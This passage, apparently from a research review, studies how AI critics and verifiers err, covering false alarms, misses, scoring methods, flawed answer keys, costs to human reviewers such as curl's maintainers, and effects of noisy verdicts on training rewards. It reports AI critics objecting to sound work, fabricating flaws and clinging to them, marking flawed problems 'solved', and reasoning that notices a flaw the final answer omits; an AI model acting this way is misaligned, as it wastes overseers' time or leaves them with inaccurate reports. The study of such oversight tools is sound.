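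The quality of a paired test depends on the evidence that one version is sound and the other is not. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses mechanics problems, where calculation can settle this. In one problem, a beam rests on ground that can push it up but cannot hold it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. The sound version includes a gauge reading that matches this. The flawed version changes the reading to put that end 2.84 mm below its starting position, which is impossible. Two independent methods had to agree on every answer to one part in a million. Fourteen models then attempted 30 pairs and marked each problem "solved" or "cannot solve".

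With only 30 pairs, a model that raises no false alarms on the sound problems could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 11%. Results also vary between runs. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems in three runs, then only 12 in a fourth run about a day later. The prompt and the reported model version had not changed, and Yang and Wang could not tell whether the service had changed or the model varies that much. When they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect, Opus 5 rejected all 30, still with no false alarms. Testing a critic with one run and one answer format can therefore give very misleading results.

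### Right verdicts for the wrong reason

The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the 30 flawed mechanics problems, a nominal hit rate of 33%, but found none of the flaws. It also rejected 14 of the 30 sound problems, and in all 24 cases its only complaint was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models rejected flawed problems 279 times and named the planted flaw in 275 of those cases. Accidental hits therefore barely affect most models' scores on this test, but they account for the entire score of gpt-oss-120b and of Claude Haiku 4.5, which rejected only two flawed problems.

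How often a critic objects to the sound versions gives a rough idea of how many of its hits could be accidental. If it objects to 0.55% of sound requests, baseless objections probably explain very few of its hits. Under one prompt, GPT-4o objected to 73% of sound programs, so it might well have objected to most of the buggy ones without noticing the bug.

Some objections are partly right. In a transcript from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a critic correctly says that a program fails when its input is 0, but wrongly claims that it prints 0. The program prints 4 and should print 1. In RPCBench, Chen and colleagues handle such cases by scoring each objection 2 if it identifies the root cause, 1 if it is related but imprecise, and 0 if it is wrong. Objections to flawed requests earned 84% of the available points on average. The two weakest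 models, both versions of Llama 3.1, earned about 55% and 61%.

A critic can also find the flaw and still return the wrong verdict. Three recent Claude models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed mechanics problems. The models stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 of them they then solved a corrected version of the problem and marked the original "solved". A program that reads only the status would miss the criticism.

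RPCBench contains a more extreme version of this. In the seven models that expose their reasoning, the reasoning identified the flaw in about 79% of the flawed requests, but in 27% of those cases the final answer never mentioned it. Many of the misses therefore seem to come from a high threshold for mentioning a flaw rather than a failure to notice it. These figures cover only flawed requests, so they do not show how often the reasoning also raised doubts about sound ones.

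### Critiques that make many claims

A written critique may make five claims about a program that has two bugs, so a single verdict per program loses most of the information. Radiologists have the same problem, because one scan can show several tumours and a radiologist can mark several spots. Their free-response ROC curve plots the share of real tumours marked against the average number of false marks per scan, at each confidence threshold.

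Suppose a critic reviews five programs. Program A has two flaws, B and C have one each, and D and E are sound. The critic makes seven claims, each with a confidence from 0 to 100:

| Confidence | Program | Is the flaw real? |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | A | Yes |
| 80 | B | Yes |
| 70 | D | No |
| 60 | A | Yes |
| 45 | B | No |
| 40 | C | No |
| 30 | E | No |

An evaluator can now drop every claim below some cut-off and count what remains. The middle two columns of the next table give the coordinates of the free-response curve. The last two show what an evaluator would record from one verdict per program.

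| Cut-off | Real flaws found | False marks per program | Flawed programs objected to | Sound programs objected to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 50 | 3 of 4 | 0.2 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 25 | 3 of 4 | 0.8 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

Lowering the cut-off from 50 to 25 raises the hit rate per program from 67% to 100%, yet the critic finds no additional flaws. The rate rises because the critic now flags program C, but it does so for a problem that does not exist and still misses the real one. On the free-response curve, the same change is a horizontal move to the right, because false marks increase while the share of flaws found stays the same.

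Unlike an ordinary ROC curve, this curve has no upper limit on its horizontal axis, because a critic can invent any number of flaws. It also may never reach the top, because some flaws go unmarked at every cut-off. The area under it therefore has no fixed scale. A simple way to compare critics is by the share of flaws each finds at the same rate of false marks, say 0.2 per program.

The method needs a rule for when a claim matches a flaw. In radiology, the rule can be a maximum distance between the two on the image. In code, two comments about the same line may describe different bugs, and one bug may show up in several places, so someone has to compare causes. The method also needs a complete list of the real flaws, because a correct claim about an unlisted flaw would count as a false mark.

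### How much each flaw matters

The free-response curve counts a misspelled comment and a security hole as one flaw each. Suppose a set of programs contains two serious flaws and eight trivial ones. A critic that finds only the eight trivial flaws has found 80% of the total, while one that finds only the two serious flaws has found 20%. If a serious flaw counts ten times as much as a trivial one, the scores become 29% and 71%.

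Any such weights are debatable, and a single weighted score hides why a critic did badly. It is probably better to report three numbers per item: serious flaws found, nitpicks and hallucinated flaws. Nitpicks need their own count because they are real but minor. Counting them as hallucinated flaws would make the critic look less accurate than it is, while counting them as serious flaws would reward it for nitpicking more.

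Someone also has to decide which problems are serious, preferably before reading the critique, because critics can exaggerate how much a problem matters. A rule based on consequences is easier to apply than a general impression. Elasky and colleagues used one when they audited a collection of coding tasks. An issue was major if it could make a correct program fail a test, or if two reasonable readings of the task led to opposite verdicts. It was minor if it might confuse a reader without changing any verdict. Of the 1,231 issues they recorded, 927 were major.

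### When the answer key is wrong

That audit shows how unreliable the labels in a test can be. The collection, BigCodeBench, has 1,140 Python tasks, each with a description and a set of tests that decide whether a program is correct. The audit initially flagged 57% of the tasks. The most common issue was an ambiguous description, with 552 cases. The audit also found 358 faulty tests and 243 sets of tests so weak that a trivial program could pass.

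Weak tests make a good critic look over-critical. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) checked for weak tests in CoderEval, a collection of 460 coding problems. They first removed 59 problems whose own reference solution failed the tests. For 27 of the remaining 401, a function that did nothing, or only returned an empty or default value, passed every test. A critic that objected to such a function would be right but would be marked as raising a false alarm, as with the errors that CriticGPT found in "flawless" ChatGPT answers.

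Faulty tests have the opposite effect, because they label correct programs as flawed, and a critic that passes those programs is then wrongly recorded as missing a flaw. One BigCodeBench test required three files in the same folder to all be named "txt", which no file system allows. In an earlier experiment on the uncorrected tasks, judges who watched a debate appeared to endorse 90% of the wrong programs, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced the increase to errors in the tasks and tests.

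The audit relied on AI critics, so some of its flags may be false alarms. As a check, the team compared its results with ten publicly reported bugs and found that it had flagged nine. This suggests a high hit rate, but the check included only flawed items, so it doesn't measure how many good tasks the audit flagged.

When people re-examine every apparent false alarm, they should also recheck a random sample of the items where the critic and the answer key agree. Rechecking only the disagreements can bias the result, because corrections can only improve the critic's score.

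To learn which way a critic errs, an evaluator needs correct labels and has to measure false alarms and misses separately. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested a statistic that needs no answer key, a measure of how consistently the points on a marking checklist rank a set of answers. It was 0.5223 when computed from the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5231 when computed from an error-free answer key. In simulations with a fixed error rate, changing only how varied the answers were moved the statistic between 0.01 and 0.68, so it reflects the answers far more than the critic.

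### Estimating the true share of flawed work

Once a critic's two error rates are known, it can help estimate how much of a large body of work is flawed, even if many of its verdicts are wrong. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

If a share *p* of the work is flawed, the critic objects to a share *A* = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*FA* of all the work. Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

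$$p = \frac{A - FA}{H - FA}$$

If the critic from the earlier base-rate example, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, objects to 360 of 1,000 programs, the corrected estimate of the share that are flawed is (0.36 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 10%. Treating the objection rate as the share of flawed programs would give 36%.

The method breaks down when the denominator, Youden's *J*, is close to zero. The hit rate is then close to the false-alarm rate, so the critic objects to about the same share of the work whether nearly all of it is flawed or hardly any, and *A* barely depends on *p*. Dividing by a tiny *J* also magnifies every random fluctuation. The table assumes 1,000 programs, 10% of them flawed, and error rates known exactly.

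| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *J* | Expected objections | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 360 | ±5 points |
| 50% | 30% | 0.20 | 320 | ±14 points |
| 32% | 30% | 0.02 | 302 | ±142 points |

In practice the error rates are estimates too. Suppose a test put the false-alarm rate at 33% when it was really 30%. The estimated share of flawed work would then be 5% with the critic in the top row, −6% with the middle one and 280% with the bottom one. The formula gives no estimate when *J* is 0, because it divides by *J*.

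Even a very good critic can give a poor estimate of how much work is flawed if it was tested on few sound items. Suppose a critic catches 90% of flaws, raised no false alarms on 30 sound items, and now objects to 12% of some new work. About 13% of that work is flawed if the critic's true false-alarm rate is 0, but only about 1% is flawed if the rate is 11%, which a test with 30 sound items cannot rule out.

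The correction also assumes that the critic's error rates are the same on the new work as in the test. The hit rate of one verifier discussed earlier fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers improved. Suppose its false-alarm rate stayed at 5% and 20% of the stronger model's answers were wrong. The verifier would object to 7.4% of the answers, and a team still using the old hit rate would conclude that only about 4% were wrong.

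### How often critics object to sound work

The rates below come from tests that included both sound and flawed work. Elasky and colleagues report each outcome as a share of all cases, and the table converts these shares into error rates.

| Source | Critic | What it checked | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Wang | gpt-oss-120b | Mechanics problems | 47% | 67% |
| Gupta and Joshi | AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% |
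| Elasky and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B | Competition code | 16% | 37% |
| Gupta and Joshi | An LLM verifier | Mathematics | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| Elasky and colleagues | Qwen3.5-122B | Competition code | 5% | 27% |
| Elasky and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Competition code | 4% | 53% |
| Elasky and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Grid puzzles | 3% | 51% |
| Yang and Wang | 13 other models | Mechanics problems | 2% | 28% |
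| Elasky and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grid puzzles | 1% | 22% |
| Yang and Wang | 13 models | Worked mechanics solutions | 0.7% | 4% |
| Chen and colleagues | 11 models | Recommendation requests | 0.55% | 51% |
| Zhu | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Checklists for short answers | 0.1% | 10.4% |

In every row but one, the critic's miss rate on flawed work is higher than its false-alarm rate on sound work. The exception is AceMath-7B-RM, which rejected 39.2% of correct responses. Researchers made the wrong answers in its test data by corrupting right ones, so the errors were probably easy to catch. The model's sensitivity is good, with a *d'* of about 2.3. A reward model gives a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off between accepting and rejecting. If its scores for right and wrong answers follow the usual bell curves, a cut-off midway between the two peaks would lower the false-alarm rate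 to about 12% and raise the miss rate to about 12%.

The low false-alarm rates in RPCBench and the mechanics problems may not hold when someone asks the same models to find problems. In those tests the models were trying to answer a question, and nobody had asked them to criticise it. A high threshold for objecting makes sense there, because a person who wants a restaurant recommendation would be annoyed to get an argument.

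Two results suggest that many of them would be. In a separate task, Yang and Wang gave 13 models worked solutions to standard mechanics problems, half of them with one wrong step. The models caught 261 of the 273 flawed solutions, located the first wrong step in 259 of them, and objected to only 2 of the 273 sound ones, both times GPT-5.5. The debate critics also had the job of assessing an answer, and were free to agree or disagree with it. They were still much more likely to endorse a wrong answer than to object to a right one. (They may have been unusually lenient, because each critic was judging an answer from the same model and probably shared some of its blind spots.)

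The code reviewers from the previous section, by contrast, rejected 23% to 87% of correct HumanEval programs. Some of those models were older, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, still rejected 26% to 36%. The clearest difference is in the material. A mechanics problem states every quantity and has one answer, whereas a short program description can often be read in several ways, as the BigCodeBench audit found.

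Critics also invent flaws in clear cases, so ambiguity does not explain all of their false alarms. Between 65% and 85% of the debate critics' false alarms on code involved fabrication. In one debate, a Qwen critic traced a correct program by hand but left out the line that reduces a counter, so it got the wrong result. When the other side pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake on a grid puzzle. It worked out the right answer but misread a 6 in the proposed answer as a 7, and it kept its objection after the other side quoted the correct row.

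This evidence suggests that recent models seldom object to clear, sound work, and that misses are usually more common than false alarms. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when flaws are rare. If 1% of the work were flawed, about half of all objections would be wrong at the rates from RPCBench.

### What decides which way a critic errs

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. This holds well for simple programs that check answers. A rule that compares an answer with an answer key mostly errs by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form. In mathematics, such rules accept almost no wrong answers but recognise only 86% to 93% of right ones. In general science, they recognise only 35% to 58% of right answers. A set of tests usually errs by accepting faulty code, because it misses bugs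 in cases it doesn't cover. The builder also matters. When language models wrote new tests to repair weak ones, 62% of the new tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

Language models have no such built-in direction. The survey finds that they lean towards accepting. For example, a weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% and wrongly rejected 6.8% on medical marking criteria, and wrongly accepted 19.8% and wrongly rejected 4.4% on scientific ones. But AceMath-7B-RM leans heavily towards rejecting, and the survey's explanation can't be used to predict which way a new critic will lean.

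How often a critic raises false alarms depends on what it is checking. gpt-oss-120b objected to none of 21 sound worked solutions, about 4% of correct competition programs and 47% of sound mechanics problems that it had to solve itself. The settings differed between these tests, but a gap this large probably reflects the difference in tasks.

The evidence on differences between developers is weaker. Three critics from two developers judged the same kind of competition code, and all three missed flaws more often than they raised false alarms. In Jin and Chen's experiment, five models from five developers all leaned towards objecting. Within each experiment, the models differed in how strongly they leaned but not in which direction.

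Two models from the same developer can err in opposite directions even when both are judging programs against written descriptions. In Jin and Chen's test, OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected many correct programs and accepted almost no buggy ones. Crupi and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo, a slightly older OpenAI model, accepted about half of the wrong programs. Most of the programs it judged came from language models, and their natural mistakes may have been harder to spot than the bugs in Jin and Chen's collections.

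The survey's explanation also leaves out the effect of instructions. On nine of the mechanics pairs, Yang and Wang added a warning to check for flaws and offered "flawed" as an answer. Across all 14 models, rejections of flawed problems rose from 65% to 94%, and rejections of sound ones rose from 4% to 13%. For the same models and problems, the pooled *c* moved from about +0.7 to −0.2, from a lean toward accepting problems to a lean toward rejecting them.

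Even with identical instructions, whether a critic seems too strict or too lenient depends on how well hidden the flaws are. AceMath-7B-RM seems far too strict when it misses only 2% of errors, but at the same cut-off it would seem too lenient on errors subtle enough for it to miss half. The false-alarm rate on sound work doesn't depend on how well hidden the flaws are, so it is a better basis for comparing how readily critics object, provided that they review the same sound work under the same instructions.

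## What false alarms cost human overseers, and where the threshold should sit

Whether a critic objects to sound work too often depends on how much harm false alarms and missed flaws each do, how common flaws are, and whether people keep reading the objections.

### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Let *C*<sub>M</sub> be the loss from a miss and *C*<sub>FA</sub> the loss from a false alarm, and suppose correct verdicts cause no loss. If the chance that an item is flawed is *π*, passing it has an expected loss of *πC*<sub>M</sub> and objecting to it has an expected loss of (1 − *π*)*C*<sub>FA</sub>. Objecting therefore has the lower expected loss when the odds that the item is flawed, *π*/(1 − *π*), exceed *C*<sub>FA</sub>/*C*<sub>M</sub>.

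By Bayes' rule, these odds equal the odds before the review, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence would be if the item were flawed than if it were sound. The critic should object when

$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \beta = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C_{FA}}{C_M}$$

If the two bell curves are equally wide, the likelihood ratio at the threshold *c* is *e*^(*d'c*), so the best threshold is *c* = ln(*β*)/*d'*. This formula gives the best of all possible settings, while the restaurant experiment's break-even of 15 false alarms per miss came from comparing only two.

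The next table applies the rule to a critic with a *d'* of 2 that reviews 1,000 items, 10% of them flawed.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best *c* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Objections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.10 | 46% | 2% | 62 | 74% |
| 9 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 227 | 37% |
| 100 | −1.20 | 98.6% | 58% | 621 | 16% |
| 1,000 | −2.36 | 99.96% | 91% | 921 | 11% |

A critic that objects to 91% of sound work can therefore have the right threshold, if missed flaws do enough harm. But the calculation assumes that people check every objection. If they checked a random 80% of the 921 objections in the bottom row, they would find about 80 of the 100 flaws. If they checked all 227 objections in the second row instead, they would find 84 flaws with less than a third as many checks.

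### Which claims are worth raising

A critic that writes comments also has to decide which of its suspicions to mention. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for this in their December 2025 account of OpenAI's code reviewer. If a comment has probability *p* of being right, its expected value is

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

where *S* is the saving if the comment is right, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is the further damage if it is wrong, such as a needless change or a loss of trust. The reader pays *V* either way. The value is positive when

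$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

This is the earlier threshold for a critic's reward, *l*/(*g* + *l*), where the gain *g* from a true claim is *S* − *V* and the loss *l* from a false one is *V* + *F*. A critic rewarded in those proportions would learn to report the claims that are worth its readers' time.

Here are three comments a reviewer might make, with invented costs in minutes of a developer's time:

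| Comment | *S* | *V* | *F* | Lowest *p* worth raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This change can corrupt customer records | 600 | 15 | 30 | 7% |
| This error message is misleading | 30 | 5 | 10 | 38% |
| This code comment has a spelling mistake | 1 | 2 | 5 | None |

For the spelling mistake, the formula gives 117%. Even if the reviewer is certain, the reader spends two minutes to save one, and no probability can justify a comment that takes more time to check than it saves. Trębacz and colleagues give the similar example of a typo in a personal research notebook.

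A reviewer should therefore use different thresholds for different kinds of comments. With these costs, it should report a problem if it sees a 10% chance that records are corrupted, but not if it sees a 30% chance that an error message is misleading.

It is easy to underestimate how much effort it takes to check an objection. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz described several comments on her own code that she first thought were wrong. It took her about an hour of investigation to find that the reviewer was right. Experienced engineers hired by OpenAI to judge the comments also found this hard to do for code they did not maintain. When no person reads the objections, *V* is close to zero, which is one reason OpenAI accepts over-sensitive checks during training.

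### What OpenAI's code reviewer achieves

OpenAI favoured precision over recall (the share of real problems caught) for this reviewer, so that developers would keep using it. Trębacz and colleagues compared reviewers by having people judge their comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, given a default prompt and only the changed lines, made many high-impact comments but also many false alarms. A version trained for code review made fewer comments that were wrong or unimportant. The gains described earlier from repository access and running code make sense, because a reviewer that sees only the changed lines often has to guess how they affect the rest of the program.

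More computing time helped too. On a set of known issues, the reviewer found a large share of the serious ones with a small budget, and a larger budget mostly reduced its false alarms. (The set contained only issues that people had already confirmed, so it could not show whether any new objections were right.)

Inside OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Neither this figure nor the 46% for changes that Codex wrote measures the reviewer's precision, because authors can ignore correct comments and act on needless ones. Acting on a needless comment is especially easy when Codex makes the change for the author.

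The figure also doesn't show the reviewer's threshold, because it is an average over all comments. If half of the comments are 90% likely to be right and half are 15% likely, the average is 52.5%, even though each comment in the second half is probably wrong. To find out whether the threshold is too low, OpenAI would need to know how often the least certain comments are right and how much they save.

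Trębacz and colleagues also report that more than 80% of reactions to comments are positive. They add, without giving a figure or comparison group, that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix. The second result is more informative because it concerns the bugs themselves.

Google has long judged static analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it, by how developers respond to their warnings. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, count a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer chooses not to act on it. A correct warning therefore counts as false if the developer misunderstands it and does nothing, but a mistaken warning doesn't if it leads the developer to tidy the code. Google expects the rate of effective false positives to stay below 10% for checks that appear during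 code review.

By that definition, 47.3% of the comments from OpenAI's reviewer would count as false. The comparison is unfair to the reviewer, because static analysis tools can check only for a few patterns they detect reliably, while the reviewer looks for any bug. Google's definition is a good measure of how much attention a tool wastes, but not of whether the tool is right.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

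In most workplaces where safety matters, designers set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Most of the alarms are then false, so people may respond more slowly or stop responding. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

They also distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work when it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. Even if an alarm is oversensitive, people can fully trust its silence as long as it never misses anything.

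*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Three of the four groups also had an alarm. The 80 trials that counted included 40 failures.

| Alarm | Student's *d'* | Average time to respond to a failure |
|---|---|---|
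| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Missed 32 failures, no false alarms | 2.61 | 0.88 s |
| Missed no failures, 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s |

Both faulty alarms were right in 60% of trials and had Youden's *J* of 0.2. Yet the students with frequent false alarms did clearly worse on the gauge than those with frequent misses, and worse than those with no alarm. They accepted 93% of the true alarms but took 1.69 seconds to respond to them, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect alarm, probably because they distrusted the alarm and checked the gauge first. They still accepted 35% of the false alarms.

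False alarms reduced reliance too. While the alarm was silent, these students controlled the joystick worse than those with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge unnecessarily. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may damage trust in the whole system because people notice them at once but can overlook a miss. On the joystick task, the difference between the two faulty alarms was not statistically significant.

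A later experiment supports this asymmetry. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, found that false alarms affected both compliance and reliance, while misses did not affect compliance. The effect on reliance appeared in people's behavior but not in their stated confidence.

Results outside the laboratory are less consistent. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 497 alerts about possible collisions at five air traffic control facilities, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the alert sounded, because they were already watching the aircraft.

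Driving studies have also produced conflicting results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* found that people ignored warnings whether the system's reliability was high or low. It cites a simulator study in which false alarms helped, because drivers who ignored the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

These results suggest that false alarms do the most damage when people depend on the alarm and cannot easily check it. The students had to do arithmetic to read the gauge, while the controllers could already see the problem. Someone reading a critic's objection to a long proof is more like the students. Unlike an alarm, a critic gives reasons, which can make an objection quicker to check but can also make a false objection more convincing.

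The experiment by Dixon and colleagues is too small and artificial to predict how much trust a particular critic will lose. It had about eight students per group, and the oversensitive alarm went off in 80% of the trials that had no failure. But it is good evidence that the damage *F* from a false alarm includes slower responses to later, correct alarms. Designers who count only the minutes lost to each false alarm will therefore set the threshold too low.

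### AI-written vulnerability reports at curl

The curl project shows how false alarms burden human overseers over a longer period. curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. A small team led by its founder, Daniel Stenberg, maintains it, and anyone can report security vulnerabilities to them.

*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that in mid-2025 about 20% of the security reports sent to curl were "AI slop", and only about 5% of all reports described a genuine vulnerability. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. At one genuine vulnerability per 20 reports, the team was spending 30 to 240 person-hours for each one. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

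The project stopped paying rewards for reports on 1 February 2026. From March, the reports became much better. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) says the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%, around the level before AI-written reports became common, although reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. By October, invented reports were "practically gone", according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026).

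The number of reports and the share that were correct both rose, so the AI tools had probably become better at telling real flaws from imaginary ones. If reporters had only lowered their threshold, the number would have risen but the share would have fallen. The end of the rewards may also have discouraged people who submitted careless reports.

Yet the team's workload grew, from about two reports a week in mid-2025 to more than one a day by late May 2026. At 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, that is a rise from 3–24 person-hours a week to at least 10–84. The second range is probably too low, because better reports take longer to assess. Stenberg's slides from October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), give the time as hours to days per issue. Reviewers can quickly dismiss a false report if it has an obvious mistake, but they have to understand one that is detailed and technically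 correct.

In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg described spending nearly every day on the reports and worried about the team's health. The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports for July. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026) describes immediate relief that month and a return to neglected work, such as reviewing new features and filling gaps in the documentation. Checking reports had taken time from that work, a loss that a count of hours per report does not include.

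*[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) records that about ten reports a day arrived for more than a weekend in October. The team decided to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people could help.

#### Real bugs with the wrong label

Most of the remaining false alarms are about how much a flaw matters. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that uses AI to check open-source software, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

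| Verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

About 91% of the scanner's claims identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The one completely wrong claim had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

The maintainers had recently become stricter about what they call a vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. But they had good reasons for the change. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that AI tools try strange combinations of options that no real program is likely to use. A bug found this way resembles an overdiagnosed tumour. Calling it a vulnerability creates more work, because the team has to publish a formal advisory and users everywhere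 have to respond.

An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model had a similar pattern. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the team accepted one. It also listed about 20 ordinary bugs with hardly any false positives, which Stenberg attributed to a high threshold for certainty. The threshold for calling a bug a security problem was thus too low, even though the threshold for reporting a bug was high.

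The claim-level formula helps explain why reporters keep sending such claims. It adds up the savings and costs as if they all fell to one person, but at curl the reporter may gain credit for a vulnerability while the maintainers have to check it. Someone who bears none of *V* and little of *F* has reason to report almost anything that might be true. Stenberg says researchers almost never understate how serious a problem is.

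### When many false alarms are worth it

The best argument for an over-objecting critic is that finding one serious flaw can outweigh a lot of wasted time. In September 2026, for example, a researcher at Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer that was uploading data to it. Stenberg called it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, although an attack would be very difficult in practice. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

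By mid-November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. If about 15% of reports were right, the project had to check more than 500 reports to find them, which would have taken very roughly 800 to 6,500 person-hours at the 2025 estimate of time per report. Finding even one serious flaw in software with 30 billion installations could make that work worthwhile for the world, but it is much less worthwhile for the few people who do the checking, which is an argument for paying them.

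However, the serious flaw does not justify the minor reports that arrived with it. It came with a full demonstration that anyone could run, so it would have passed a much stricter threshold. A low threshold is worth the false alarms only if it catches serious flaws that look doubtful at first. That possibility is a good reason to report doubtful claims about serious harm, but it doesn't justify reporting trivial bugs as vulnerabilities.

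Misses can also damage trust more than false alarms do. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* cites research to that effect and favours a low threshold for a system that checks pills, because a false alarm causes a brief interruption while a miss could lead to a patient getting the wrong drug. A low threshold is easier to accept here than in code review, since a pharmacist can check an alarm by looking at the pill.

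People may also treat a reviewer's silence as proof that the work is sound. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes over-reliance as a recognised source of bad outcomes in computer-aided decisions. Trębacz has already seen developers at OpenAI start to rely on the code reviewer to check that code is safe.

A good critic can find nothing even when problems remain. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more in curl. Within days, the security company Aisle found six more vulnerabilities, according to its own account, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026).

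More false alarms would be a wasteful way to keep people alert. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the students whose alarm missed 80% of failures caught 95% of those failures themselves. They knew from the start that the alarm would miss things, and they saw after every trial whether they had been right. Users of an AI code reviewer rarely get either kind of information. If it misses one serious bug in 20, they have few chances to learn that it misses any, and they may not discover a missed bug for months.

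## What false alarms do when a critic's verdict is the training reward

OpenAI accepts over-sensitive checks in training, where false alarms waste no one's time because nobody reads the critic's objections. These checks can also use extra information about a task, which reduces the need to guess what a developer wanted. But Trębacz and colleagues cite no experiment in support of this policy, and they warn that a model trained too hard to pass such a check may learn "overly cautious or stylised outputs". Other researchers have since tested fairly thoroughly how false alarms affect a trained model's accuracy, but they have paid much less attention to its style.

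### How verdicts change a model

Many of these experiments use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares a model's answers with each other. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight. The critic gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it objects. GRPO calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

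If the critic passes two answers out of eight, those two each have an advantage of +1.73 and the other six each have −0.58. If it rejects all eight, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

*Rate or Fate?* works out what a critic's errors do to this process. The critic passes a right answer with probability 1 − *FA* and a wrong answer with probability 1 − *H*, so right answers earn (1 − *FA*) − (1 − *H*) more on average. This difference is *H* − *FA*, or Youden's *J*. Subtracting the group average leaves it unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, *σ*, gives

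$$\text{average advantage of right answers} - \text{average advantage of wrong answers} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

Training shifts the model towards right answers if *J* is above zero and towards wrong answers if *J* is negative. If *J* is zero, training doesn't shift the model in either direction.

An experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and about 10,000 Python tasks supports this. The researchers ran each program's tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems. Training on perfect verdicts raised this to 20.8%. Verdicts with a *J* of zero barely changed it, to 13.4%, and verdicts with a *J* of −0.1 reduced it to 0.16%.

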